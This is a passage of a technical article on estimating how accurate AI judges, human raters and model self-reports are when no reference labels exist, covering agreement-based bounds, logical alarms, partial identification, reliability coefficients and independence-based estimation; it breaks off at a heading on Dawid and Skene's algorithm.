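# Estimating the accuracy of AI judges, human raters and model self-reports when no source has a track record

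## The sources, the missing record and what is being estimated

Researchers and developers assess AI systems largely by collecting verdicts. Another AI model or a human rater marks an answer as correct or incorrect, or the system describes its own behavior. People normally check how accurate such verdicts are by comparing a sample of them with answers known to be right. Often nobody has made that comparison, so the accuracy of the judge, rater or self-description is unknown and can only be estimated from the verdicts themselves, together with assumptions about how they arose.

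In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven model families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a judge decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli could grade the judges because an earlier project had collected 100 human labels for every pair. Without those labels, we would have to estimate the judges' accuracy from a table of unchecked verdicts with 1,000 rows and nine columns.

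Many users of AI judges are in roughly this position. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1 percent of the papers from before 2023 used an AI judge. In 2025, 46 percent did, more than used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers with an AI judge, only 254 compared its verdicts with human ones. Another 179 ran both kinds of evaluation but reported no comparison. About three quarters of those 179 had scored at least one quality both ways, so a lack of data does not fully explain the missing comparisons.

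Human raters often lack a documented track record too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined the reporting of 2,667 rating tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported how raters were recruited for 90.4 percent of the tasks, but gave information on training for only 18.7 percent, and they often left out how well the raters agreed. Some raters may have received training that the papers didn't mention, but readers still have little evidence of how often those raters were right.

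The question is how much we can learn from unchecked verdicts about how often their sources are right. We also need to know which assumptions let us estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement, and when an average over many sources is informative about one of them.

### Terms

A source is anything that gives a verdict, such as one of Kohli's nine judges, a crowd worker who labels the same sentences, or a model that reports how often it gives way under pressure. A class of sources is a group that someone averages over, such as "current AI judges" or "crowd workers on this task". The reference answer, or gold label, is the answer that verdicts are checked against. Kohli used the majority choice of the 100 annotators. A source has a track record once someone has compared its past verdicts with reference answers.

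Accuracy is always measured against a reference answer, which may itself be wrong, so an accuracy figure is only as reliable as the reference answers behind it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human evaluation as the truth and acknowledge that this assumes raters agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. That assumption can be doubtful in medicine. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, cite 60 melanoma cases in which specialists examined tissue samples, the procedure dermatologists treat as the gold standard. The specialists' agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

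A source's accuracy, *p*, is the share of its verdicts that are correct. A judge that is right on 80 of 100 answers has *p* = 0.8. For yes/no verdicts, the edge over chance, *a* = 2*p* − 1, is sometimes more convenient. It is 0 for guessing, 1 for a source that is always right, and 0.6 for the judge above.

A single accuracy figure mixes two abilities. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that a source accepts: a judge that accepts 90 of 100 correct answers has a sensitivity of 0.9. Specificity is the share of true negatives that it rejects, so a judge that rejects 70 of 100 wrong answers has a specificity of 0.7. How much each contributes depends on the prevalence, the share of items whose true answer is "yes". If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the prevalence is 0.5. In symbols, with π for the prevalence,

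*p* = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

Lee and colleagues use a judge with these two rates, 0.9 and 0.7, as their example. Here is how it would judge two different sets of 1,000 answers, on average.

| | 500 answers correct | 900 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 450 | 810 |
| Correct answers rejected | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 350 | 70 |
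| Accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Share of "correct" verdicts that are right | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Share of "incorrect" verdicts that are right | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The judge is the same in both columns. Its accuracy is eight points higher on the second set only because that set has a larger share of correct answers, which the judge assesses more accurately than incorrect ones. Its pass rate overstates the share of correct answers in the first set (60 percent passed, 50 percent correct) and understates it in the second (84 percent passed, 90 percent correct).

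When the items that matter are rare, a source can look very accurate while missing nearly all of them. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had three AI models check 348 sentence pairs from a grammar test. Each pair had one sentence meant to be acceptable and a near-identical one meant to be unacceptable. Human raters failed to support the intended label on 19 pairs, or 5.5 percent. The AI panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 94.9 percent of the pairs, more often than a panel of five humans did, but approving every label would have scored about 94.5 percent. The AI panel caught only 11 percent of the bad labels, while a single human caught 47 percent. Nineteen pairs are few, and the AI panel did better on a larger French set, where it caught 39 percent of the bad labels against 50 percent for a single human.

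Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. If a judge assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 100 verdicts and about 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a judge that is right 60 percent of the time and always gives 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

Two sources are conditionally independent if, given the true answer, an error by one doesn't change the probability that the other errs. Two such judges that each err on 10 percent of items, whatever the true answer, will both err on about 1 percent. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been conditionally independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

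### Consistency is not accuracy

A judge that answers "correct" to everything gives the same verdict every time, so asking it again cannot reveal that it never identifies a wrong answer. Its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and its accuracy equals the prevalence of correct answers, so it is 90 percent accurate on a set where nine in ten answers are correct and 10 percent accurate on a set where one in ten is.

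Real judges can partly resemble this caricature. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested AI judges that pick the better of two responses. The small open model Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges tested, 0.992 where 1 is perfect repetition. The judges also received every pair in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B favored one position about 69 percent of the time. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, it matched the reference answer on 64.5 percent of items. Consistency still rules out one kind of error, since a judge that gives opposite verdicts on the same item must be wrong once, but a consistent judge can be inaccurate in other ways.

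Agreement between different sources has the same weakness, because judges that always agree may all be right or all be wrong. In a small comparison on European Court of Human Rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three AI judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale). But each judge correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of this low correlation must come from the human scores, because an average of three people who barely agree is a noisy reference answer. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the judges shared a pattern, but weaker evidence of how wrong that pattern was.

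A sharper test changes the item itself. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge: its verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and should change when a minimal edit does. Judges matched for high steadiness scored 0.945 on the first condition and 0.319 on the second. They were steady partly because they failed to respond to changes that mattered.

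### How a record can be missing

"No track record" covers three situations, and they leave an investigator with quite different material.

In the first case, every verdict has a known source but nobody has checked it. This is Kohli's table without the human labels, which still shows which judges agree with each other, on which items, and how often. Even well-studied benchmarks quickly end up in this position. MT-Bench, a popular set of paired chatbot answers, comes with about 5,000 human judgments. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) reports that 269 MT-Bench comparisons had at least two human votes, and that 25 of those also had verdicts from both GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors.

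Other datasets keep the verdicts but not the record of who gave each one. A team collects five or ten labels per item, merges them into one, and publishes the result. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four degrees of disclosure. The most common is a single merged label. Some teams publish the share of votes for each label, others publish each rater's labels under an anonymous identifier, and a few also include the raters' social background. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) still lists merged-only releases among the obstacles to its analysis.

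Estimating accuracy depends most on having individual labels, not just vote shares. Lionetti and colleagues complain that merging labels into one hides even the difference between an image that six of ten experts called positive and one that all ten did. Vote shares preserve that difference, but they don't show whether the four experts who dissented on one image also dissented on the next. Without that link, nobody can calculate how often any one rater agrees with the rest. A random number can replace the rater's name, provided it stays the same from item to item. Some dataset makers don't keep even that. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowd-labeled data, includes an entry from a team that deliberately kept no way to connect annotators to their responses.

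Merging labels can discard a lot of information. In one sentiment dataset with 1,481 raters, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that about a third agreed only weakly with the majority label. Those raters may have been careless, or they may have had good reason to read the texts differently. Someone with only the merged file could not tell which, or even see that these raters had disagreed with the majority.

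The third situation is a new source with no verdicts at all, such as a judge released this morning or a rater on the first day. One possible substitute is its predecessor's record. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested how well this works for AI judges. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on one benchmark from 46.3 to 61.7 percent. On another, the largest of the four Qwen3 models tested did no better than the smallest (76.9 against 77.9 percent). Successive MiniMax releases showed no reliable difference, and no judge came first on all four datasets.

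A source's accuracy depends on the task. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on several benchmarks by chance-corrected agreement with the reference answers, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and next to last on JudgeBench. A judge with a long record on one kind of question is therefore, to some degree, an untested source on another. Companies also sometimes alter the models they host without changing the name, so a judge's past record may no longer apply. Norman and colleagues note that this risk affects their own figures.

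### Three targets

People who ask "how accurate are these judges?" may want any of three numbers. Kohli's panel, with the human labels restored, gives an example of each.

One quantity to estimate is the accuracy of each source. The nine judges ranged from 64.4 percent (GPT-4o-mini) to 71.8 percent (Qwen3-32B), and anyone deciding which judge to keep needs these separate figures. Another is the average accuracy of the class, which is 67.5 percent for the nine judges. One would use this average to estimate the accuracy of a tenth judge that has no verdicts yet, but it doesn't show how much the judges differ. The average would be the same if all nine judges were at 67.5 percent or if there were an even mix of judges at 95 and 40 percent. It also covers only these nine models on this task. The average for "current AI judges" may be different, and nobody has sampled that class systematically.

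The remaining target is the probability that a particular verdict is right. Anyone acting on a single verdict needs this probability, which can differ greatly from the judge's overall accuracy. On the 319 sentence pairs where all nine judges gave the same label, that label was correct 90.9 percent of the time, far above the accuracy of any single judge. In the table above, a judge with an accuracy of 88 percent is right less than half the time when its verdict is "incorrect", because wrong answers are so scarce in that set that it rejects more correct answers than wrong ones.

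What can be estimated depends on why the record is missing. If the labels have been merged, we can't estimate the accuracy of any individual source, but we can still estimate how likely a given merged label is to be right. A brand-new source hasn't given any verdicts to assess, so we can only estimate the accuracy of the class it belongs to.

### Sources that speak about themselves

Judges and raters usually give verdicts on the same items, so if one judge marks an answer correct and another marks it incorrect, an observer knows that one of them is wrong without knowing which. Differences between models' self-reports don't reveal errors in this way, because each model reports on its own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict, for instance, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then compared each prediction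 with that model's measured rate, which serves as the reference answer.

A table of model self-reports has the same rows and columns as a table of judges' verdicts, but the entries in a row answer different questions, because each model reports on itself. Agreement between self-reports therefore isn't evidence of accuracy in the way that agreement between judges is. For example, if one model reports that it gives way on fewer than one question in ten and another reports that it gives way more often than that, both can be right, and if both report fewer than one in ten, one may still be wrong.

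## What agreement between sources shows without further assumptions

When sources give opposite answers to the same yes/no item, some of them must be wrong, and the split limits how many. When *m* of *k* sources answer "yes", *k* − *m* are wrong if the true answer is "yes", and *m* are wrong if it is "no". Adding up the smaller of these two numbers over all items gives the fewest mistakes the group can have made, and adding up the larger gives the most.

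### Bounds from vote splits

Suppose five judges mark 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect. They are unanimous on 70 percent, split 4–1 on 20 percent and 3–2 on the other 10 percent.

| Split | Answers | Fewest wrong verdicts | Most wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 700 | 0 | 3,500 |
| 4–1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 3–2 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 4,600 |

Of the 5,000 verdicts, at least 400 and at most 4,600 are wrong, so the judges' average accuracy lies between 8 and 92 percent. It is 92 percent if the majority is right on every answer and 8 percent if it is always wrong. Both cases are consistent with the votes, because if every true answer were reversed, an accuracy of *p* would become 1 − *p* and the votes would stay the same. Assuming that the judges beat guessing on average rules out everything below 50 percent, but still leaves a range of 42 points.

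This calculation doesn't require knowing which judge cast which vote, so it works on datasets that publish only vote counts, but it therefore gives only an average across judges.

Many studies report only how often pairs of sources disagree, which gives a slightly weaker limit than the vote splits. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) states that for yes/no verdicts, the average error rate equals the rate at which two sources are both wrong plus half the rate at which they disagree. The average error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. In the example, a randomly chosen pair of judges disagrees on 14 percent of the answers, so the judges' average error rate is at least 7 percent. The vote splits gave a minimum of 8 percent. The one-point difference comes from the 3–2 splits, where at least two judges must be wrong together even if the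 majority is right.

With three or more possible answers, the upper limit on accuracy still holds, since at best the most popular answer is right every time. The lower limit can fall to zero, because the right answer may be one that no source chose.

Machine-learning researchers have tried using disagreement to estimate error as well as to bound it. *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) trained two classifiers on separate halves of a training set and counted how often they disagreed on unlabeled examples. When the training examples were a random sample, the estimate was below the classifiers' true error on every dataset tested. It was closer when the training examples were deliberately chosen to be hard, in which case cross-validation, the standard method, greatly overestimated the error.

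### Proving that some judge falls short

A user may care less about the average than about whether every judge meets a minimum standard, such as being right on more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this question into a linear programme, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The counts of the judges' verdicts are known, and the unknowns are how many items have each true label and how many of those each judge got right.

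Suppose a judge marks four of ten answers correct and six incorrect. Before anyone sees the verdicts, there are 286 possible combinations of three numbers: how many answers are correct, how many of those the judge marks correct, and how many of the incorrect answers it marks incorrect. The verdict totals leave 35 (5 × 7), because zero to four of the "correct" verdicts can be right, and zero to six of the "incorrect" ones. These include a perfect score and a score of zero, so one judge's totals never rule out perfection. A second judge's totals can show that the two judges aren't both perfect, because perfect judges would mark the same number of answers correct.

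*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives an example in which AI models graded the answers of Google's PaLM 2 to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers incorrect, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 incorrect and 47 correct. The two graders cannot both be right more than half the time on the correct answers and more than half the time on the incorrect ones. If they were, fewer than 54 answers would be incorrect and fewer than 94 would be correct, which is too few to make up 281.

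- Mistral Large can have caught at most 27 incorrect answers. For that to be more than half of them, there must be fewer than 54.
- GPT-4 Turbo can have recognized at most 47 correct answers. For that to be more than half, there must be fewer than 94 correct answers, and so more than 187 incorrect ones.

The number of incorrect answers cannot be both below 54 and above 187, so at least one of the two judges misses the standard. This proof uses only the two judges' totals. The answer key shows that both missed it. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognized 21 of the 44 correct ones.

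Whether the alarm goes off depends on which other judges are on the panel. Claude Haiku graded the same answers and marked 146 incorrect. If it and Mistral Large had been the only judges, the alarm would not have gone off, even though Mistral Large missed nearly nine in ten of the incorrect answers. This is because both judges could have met the standard if about 40 of the answers were incorrect.

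Comparing judges' verdicts item by item can reveal errors that their totals don't. Suppose two judges each mark 10 of 20 answers correct. Those totals are consistent with both judges being perfect. But if they never mark the same answer correct, they disagree on all 20, so one of them is wrong about each answer and their average accuracy is 50 percent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* makes the same point with judges who choose between three labels.

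If the judges on a panel agree on every item, their accuracy could still be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Enough disagreement can therefore prove that a panel contains a failing judge, but the absence of such disagreement is no evidence that the judges are accurate.

In principle, the alarm has no false positives as long as the search covers every possible set of true answers. That condition fails in an example from *No-Knowledge Alarms*, where two graders each judge 25 MT-Bench comparisons. One grader prefers the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and calls 10 ties. The other grader's totals are 4, 18 and 3. The paper reports that the two can't both be right more than half the time on every label, but if the true counts are 6, 15 and 4, both can be right on at least two thirds of the items with each label.

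Even a logically sound alarm doesn't identify which judge is failing. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which gives no information about the cause of the fire. The alarm also depends on each item having a right answer, so the questions may be at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same logic to the human experts whose votes become answer keys. Human experts agreed on about 80 percent of MT-Bench judgments. If two experts disagree on 20 percent of items, their average accuracy can be at most 90 percent, assuming each item has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel wants anyone who publishes an answer key built from expert votes to report the accuracy that the experts' disagreements allow.

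### When errors may be related in any way

Vote splits set an upper limit on the judges' average accuracy but don't limit the prevalence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for panels whose errors may depend on one another in any way. Such dependence is a realistic worry, since Kohli found that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

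Write π for the prevalence and *p*(*u*) for the share of items that receive a particular pattern of votes *u*, such as "yes" from the first two judges and "no" from the third. Let *q*₁(*u*) be the share of true positives that receive this pattern and *q*₀(*u*) the share of true negatives. Then

*p*(*u*) = π × *q*₁(*u*) + (1 − π) × *q*₀(*u*).

Only *p* is observable. Suppose the votes are independent of the truth, so that *q*₁ and *q*₀ both equal *p*. The right-hand side becomes π*p*(*u*) + (1 − π)*p*(*u*), which is *p*(*u*) whatever the value of π. Every prevalence from 0 to 1 therefore fits the observed votes perfectly.

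Judges can agree because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature. If they all accept long answers and reject short ones, they will agree almost perfectly, but their agreement will provide no evidence of correctness unless length is correlated with correctness. Someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell this panel from one whose members agree because they recognize correct answers.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't help. Chen and colleagues show that 95 percent confidence intervals that are valid whatever the truth must cover, on average, at least 95 percent of the range from 0 to 1. An analyst could get the same coverage by ignoring the data and reporting the whole range 95 percent of the time.

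Economists and statisticians have several formal versions of the assumption that correct answers attract at least as many "yes" votes as incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues go through three of them, and none narrows the range when added. "At least as many" includes "equally many", so votes unrelated to the truth still satisfy the assumption. Requiring "more" would make almost no difference, because the excess could be as small as one likes.

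An assumption about the size of the difference does help. Suppose someone asks one model the same question in five wordings, and the average item gets three "yes" answers. If truly positive items average at least 3.5 and truly negative items at most 2.5, the prevalence must be between 20 and 86 percent. But researchers need some basis for those margins other than the unchecked answers. To get a single figure, they need still stronger assumptions. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), for instance, assumes that errors are independent given any shared causes that the researcher can observe.

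An AI judge's grades can sometimes rank models even when they can't establish how accurate each model is. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) finds that without reference answers, unlimited data generally can't reveal a judge's error rates, even if those rates are the same for every model graded. With pass/fail grades, however, equal error rates across models are enough to rank the models, provided the judge passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Under those conditions, if one model passes 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, the first must be more accurate by at least ten points, because the judge's mistakes can only shrink the gap in pass rates.

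The result fails with three or more grades. Suppose a judge gives one model the lowest of three grades on 40 percent of its answers and the highest on 60 percent, and always gives another model the middle grade. If the judge is always right, the first model is better, with an average of 2.2 against 2.0. If the judge always swaps the middle and top grades, the second model is better despite the same recorded grades, with a true average of 3.0 against 1.6. Such a swap is extreme, but milder errors can reverse the order of models whose averages are closer.

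### What checked error rates add

Someone who has checked a judge on other items may be able to put a floor under its sensitivity and specificity. Chen and colleagues show how those floors limit the prevalence without any assumption about how the judges' errors are related. Let *w* be the share of items the judge accepts, *a* the lowest plausible sensitivity and *b* the lowest plausible specificity. The accepted items consist of true positives that the judge recognized and true negatives that it let through:

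*w* = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is at least π*a*, and the second can't be negative. So *w* is at least π*a*, which gives the upper limit

π ≤ *w*/*a*.

For the lower limit, the judge can accept at most all of the true positives and a share 1 − *b* of the true negatives. So *w* is at most π + (1 − π)(1 − *b*), and rearranging gives

π ≥ (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b*.

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passed 60 percent of a set in which half the answers were correct. If those two rates are only lower bounds, the prevalence is between 43 percent (0.3/0.7) and 67 percent (0.6/0.9). If they are exact, the equation for *w* has a single solution, 50 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from having only lower bounds on the judge's rates.

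Chen and colleagues applied the limits to 1,000 responses that three AI models had labeled as toxic or not. Experts had determined the true labels, and 65.0 percent of the responses were toxic. GPT-4 labeled 56.2 percent as toxic, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871.

| What the analyst uses | Lowest possible share toxic | Highest possible share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's verdicts and error rates | 49.7% | 70.7% |
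| The same, allowing for sampling error in the error rates | 46.8% | 74.4% |
| Only the number of models that flagged each response, with average error rates | 34.8% | 73.1% |

All three ranges contain the true figure, but the error rates came from the same 1,000 responses, so this doesn't test the ranges on new ones. The floors would hold on new responses only if the models made mistakes at similar rates.

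Adding votes from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 didn't narrow GPT-4's range, even when the analysis used the full pattern of votes. Counting the flags without tracking which model gave each one nearly doubled the range's width. A vote count treats two flags from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, a pattern found on 25 percent of the responses, the same as two flags from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, although the first pair is better evidence. Agreement among all three models wasn't a safe substitute for checking, since they unanimously passed 14.2 percent of the toxic responses and unanimously flagged 4.3 percent of the harmless ones.

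One judge's track record also puts bounds on the accuracy of judges without one. If a judge errs on a share *e* of yes/no items and disagrees with a second judge on a share *d*, the second judge's error rate must be at least the difference between *e* and *d* and at most their sum. It is lowest when the disagreements include as many of the first judge's mistakes as possible, and highest when they include none. In the toxicity data, GPT-4 was wrong on 17.8 percent of the responses and disagreed with Claude 2 on 39.4 percent. Claude 2's accuracy therefore had to be between 42.8 and 78.4 percent, and it was 52.6 percent. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with GPT-4 on 17.5 percent, so its accuracy had to be between 64.7 and 99.7 percent, and it was 72.7 percent.

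### Why reliability coefficients don't fill the gap

Psychologists have long computed the reliability of tests from the answers alone, and some researchers now apply the same coefficients to AI judges. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, is one of the oldest. It applies when a judge checks each response against a list of *K* yes/no elements:

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*s*²),

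where *p*ⱼ is the share of responses marked as containing element *j* and *s*² is the variance of the responses' total scores. The coefficient is high when responses that contain one element tend to contain the others too, so that the totals spread out. It requires no reference answers, and it's tempting to read a high value as a sign of a good judge.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether KR-20 can be read as a judge's reliability. The test used short science answers, each built to include some of ten listed elements and omit the rest, so the correct verdict on every element was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72 percent of the elements. KR-20 was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones, so anyone who read it as reliability would rate Haiku and a flawless judge almost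 the same.

The near-match is partly luck. When Zhu added random errors to the error-free verdicts at Claude Haiku's error rates, KR-20 fell to about 0.47. The model's actual errors clustered within certain answers and questions, which pushed the coefficient back up. If a judge is lenient toward one answer, it marks several missing elements as present, which makes the elements look more consistent with one another. The sample also had only 13 questions, and the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two coefficients ran from about −0.07 to 0.07.

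Zhu's simulations provide stronger evidence. They held the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent and changed only how much the answers differed from one another. When every answer had the same 50 percent chance of containing each element, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When that chance ranged from 10 to 90 percent across answers, it averaged 0.68. KR-20 also barely changed when the judge's error rate doubled and the answers were more varied, going from 0.451 at 10 percent error to 0.457 at 20 percent.

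KR-20 separates variation between answers from variation between elements and treats the rest as noise. A single judge working from a single prompt contributes no separate variation, so its errors blend into the other parts. Two other coefficients that need no reference answers have the same limitation. The dependability index compares squared distances from a pass mark, and the Livingston–Lewis estimate asks how often a pass or fail would match the result on a wider pool of checklist elements. With a pass mark of five elements out of ten, Zhu obtained these values:

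| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pass/fail decisions that are right | 0.928 | 1 |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

The last two coefficients are higher for the judge that makes mistakes than for the one that makes none. The experiment covers one judge and artificial answers, but any design with a single judge and prompt would lack the same source of variation.

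These coefficients measure properties of the checklist, such as whether its elements rank the answers consistently. It is a mistake to attribute the result to the judge. Zhu points out that Choi and colleagues (2026) treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge, although reliability also depends on how varied the judged samples are.

Zhu recommends rewording the judge's instructions and measuring how much its scores change. This requires no reference answers, but it shows only how steady the judge is.

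## Estimating accuracy from agreement when errors are independent

When sources' errors may be related in any way, agreement gives only a wide range for their accuracy. Assuming conditional independence can narrow that range to a single figure for each source. Under this assumption, judges make the same mistake only by coincidence, so two judges that beat guessing agree mainly because both are right. A judge that often agrees with the others is therefore probably accurate. With three judges, the agreement rates are enough to calculate each judge's accuracy.

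### Three judges

If "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1 for both verdicts and true answers, then multiplying a judge's verdict by the true answer gives +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product over all items is *p* − (1 − *p*), which is the judge's edge over chance, *a*.

The true answers are missing, but anyone can multiply two judges' verdicts together. The result is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. It also equals the product of the two judges' right-or-wrong scores, because the true answer enters twice and cancels out (+1 and −1 both square to 1). If the errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

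mean of *v*₁*v*₂ = *a*₁ × *a*₂.

This step also assumes that each judge errs equally often on items whose true label is positive and items whose true label is negative. If two judges both did well on positives and badly on negatives, they would err on the same items more often than they would by chance, even if their errors were independent within each class.

One equation with two unknowns has no single solution, but a third judge brings two more equations and only one more unknown. Multiplying *a*₁*a*₂ by *a*₁*a*₃ and dividing by *a*₂*a*₃ leaves *a*₁ squared. Writing *m*₁₂ for the mean product of judges 1 and 2, and so on,

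*a*₁ = √(*m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃).

Suppose the judges' accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so their edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the mean product is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

| Judges | Agreement rate | Mean product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 | 0.24 |

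An analyst who sees only the agreement rates can calculate *a*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation for the other two judges gives edges of 0.6 and 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

These judges are unanimous on 51 percent of items and split 2–1 on the rest. These splits alone show only that the judges' average accuracy is between 16 and 84 percent. Adding the independence assumption gives an average of 80 percent.

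Estimating accuracy from agreement is less precise than checking answers directly. With 1,000 items, the standard error of judge 1's estimated accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 points if all 1,000 had reference answers. For this judge, using agreement on 1,000 unchecked items gives about the same precision as checking 145 items.

The estimates become much less precise when a judge is close to guessing. If judge 3 were right on 52 percent of items, it would agree with the other two on 51.6 and 51.2 percent. With 1,000 items, each of those rates has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the data could hardly distinguish them from the 50 percent expected by chance. If judge 3 were guessing, the formula for *a*₁ would divide zero by zero.

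### Counting unknowns

Two judges who agree on 74 percent of items could have accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, about 85 percent each, or 100 and 74 percent.

The problem is harder when sensitivity and specificity may differ. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) count the unknowns and the possible verdict patterns for medical observers. Each of *R* observers has a sensitivity and a specificity, and the population has a prevalence, which makes 2*R* + 1 unknowns. The observers' yes/no verdicts can form 2^*R* patterns. The shares of items with each pattern must add up to 1, so 2^*R* − 1 of them are free to vary.

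| Observers | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Two observers leave five unknowns with three equations, however many items they judge. Three observers are the fewest for which the equations can have a definite solution. (Equal error rates on both classes would reduce the unknowns for two observers to three. Two would then be enough unless the prevalence was exactly 50 percent, but an analyst without reference answers can seldom justify that assumption.)

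Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution. For example, a third observer who guesses adds four free frequencies but no information about the other two observers.

### The mirror-image solution

The square root in the three-judge formula has both a positive and a negative solution. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. The product of any two edges would be the same as before, so these judges would also agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of items.

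The ambiguity remains even when a source's sensitivity and specificity differ. Reversing every true answer changes the prevalence from π to 1 − π, each source's sensitivity to 1 minus its old specificity, and its specificity to 1 minus its old sensitivity. Every pattern of votes keeps the same probability, so more data cannot help an analyst choose between the two solutions.

Making the choice requires information beyond the votes. Since the reversal affects all the sources together, knowing that one particular source does better than chance is enough. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, suggest using doctors' existing knowledge that an established test's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume instead that more than half of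 the sources do better than chance, without specifying which ones.

A judge can beat chance in this sense and still be a poor grader. Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo both graded PaLM 2's arithmetic badly, yet their sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1.09 and 1.37, respectively, above the 1 expected from chance.

Some sources can be worse than chance without spoiling the estimates. In a yes/no task, a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided the analyst knows which rater is which. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that if too many raters give wrong answers on purpose, the model can't be used to identify the correct answers.

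The number of possible solutions grows with the number of labels. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) identifies raters' error rates only up to a reordering of the labels. Four labels have 24 possible orderings, and the analyst must pick the one that matches each label to its correct grade.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

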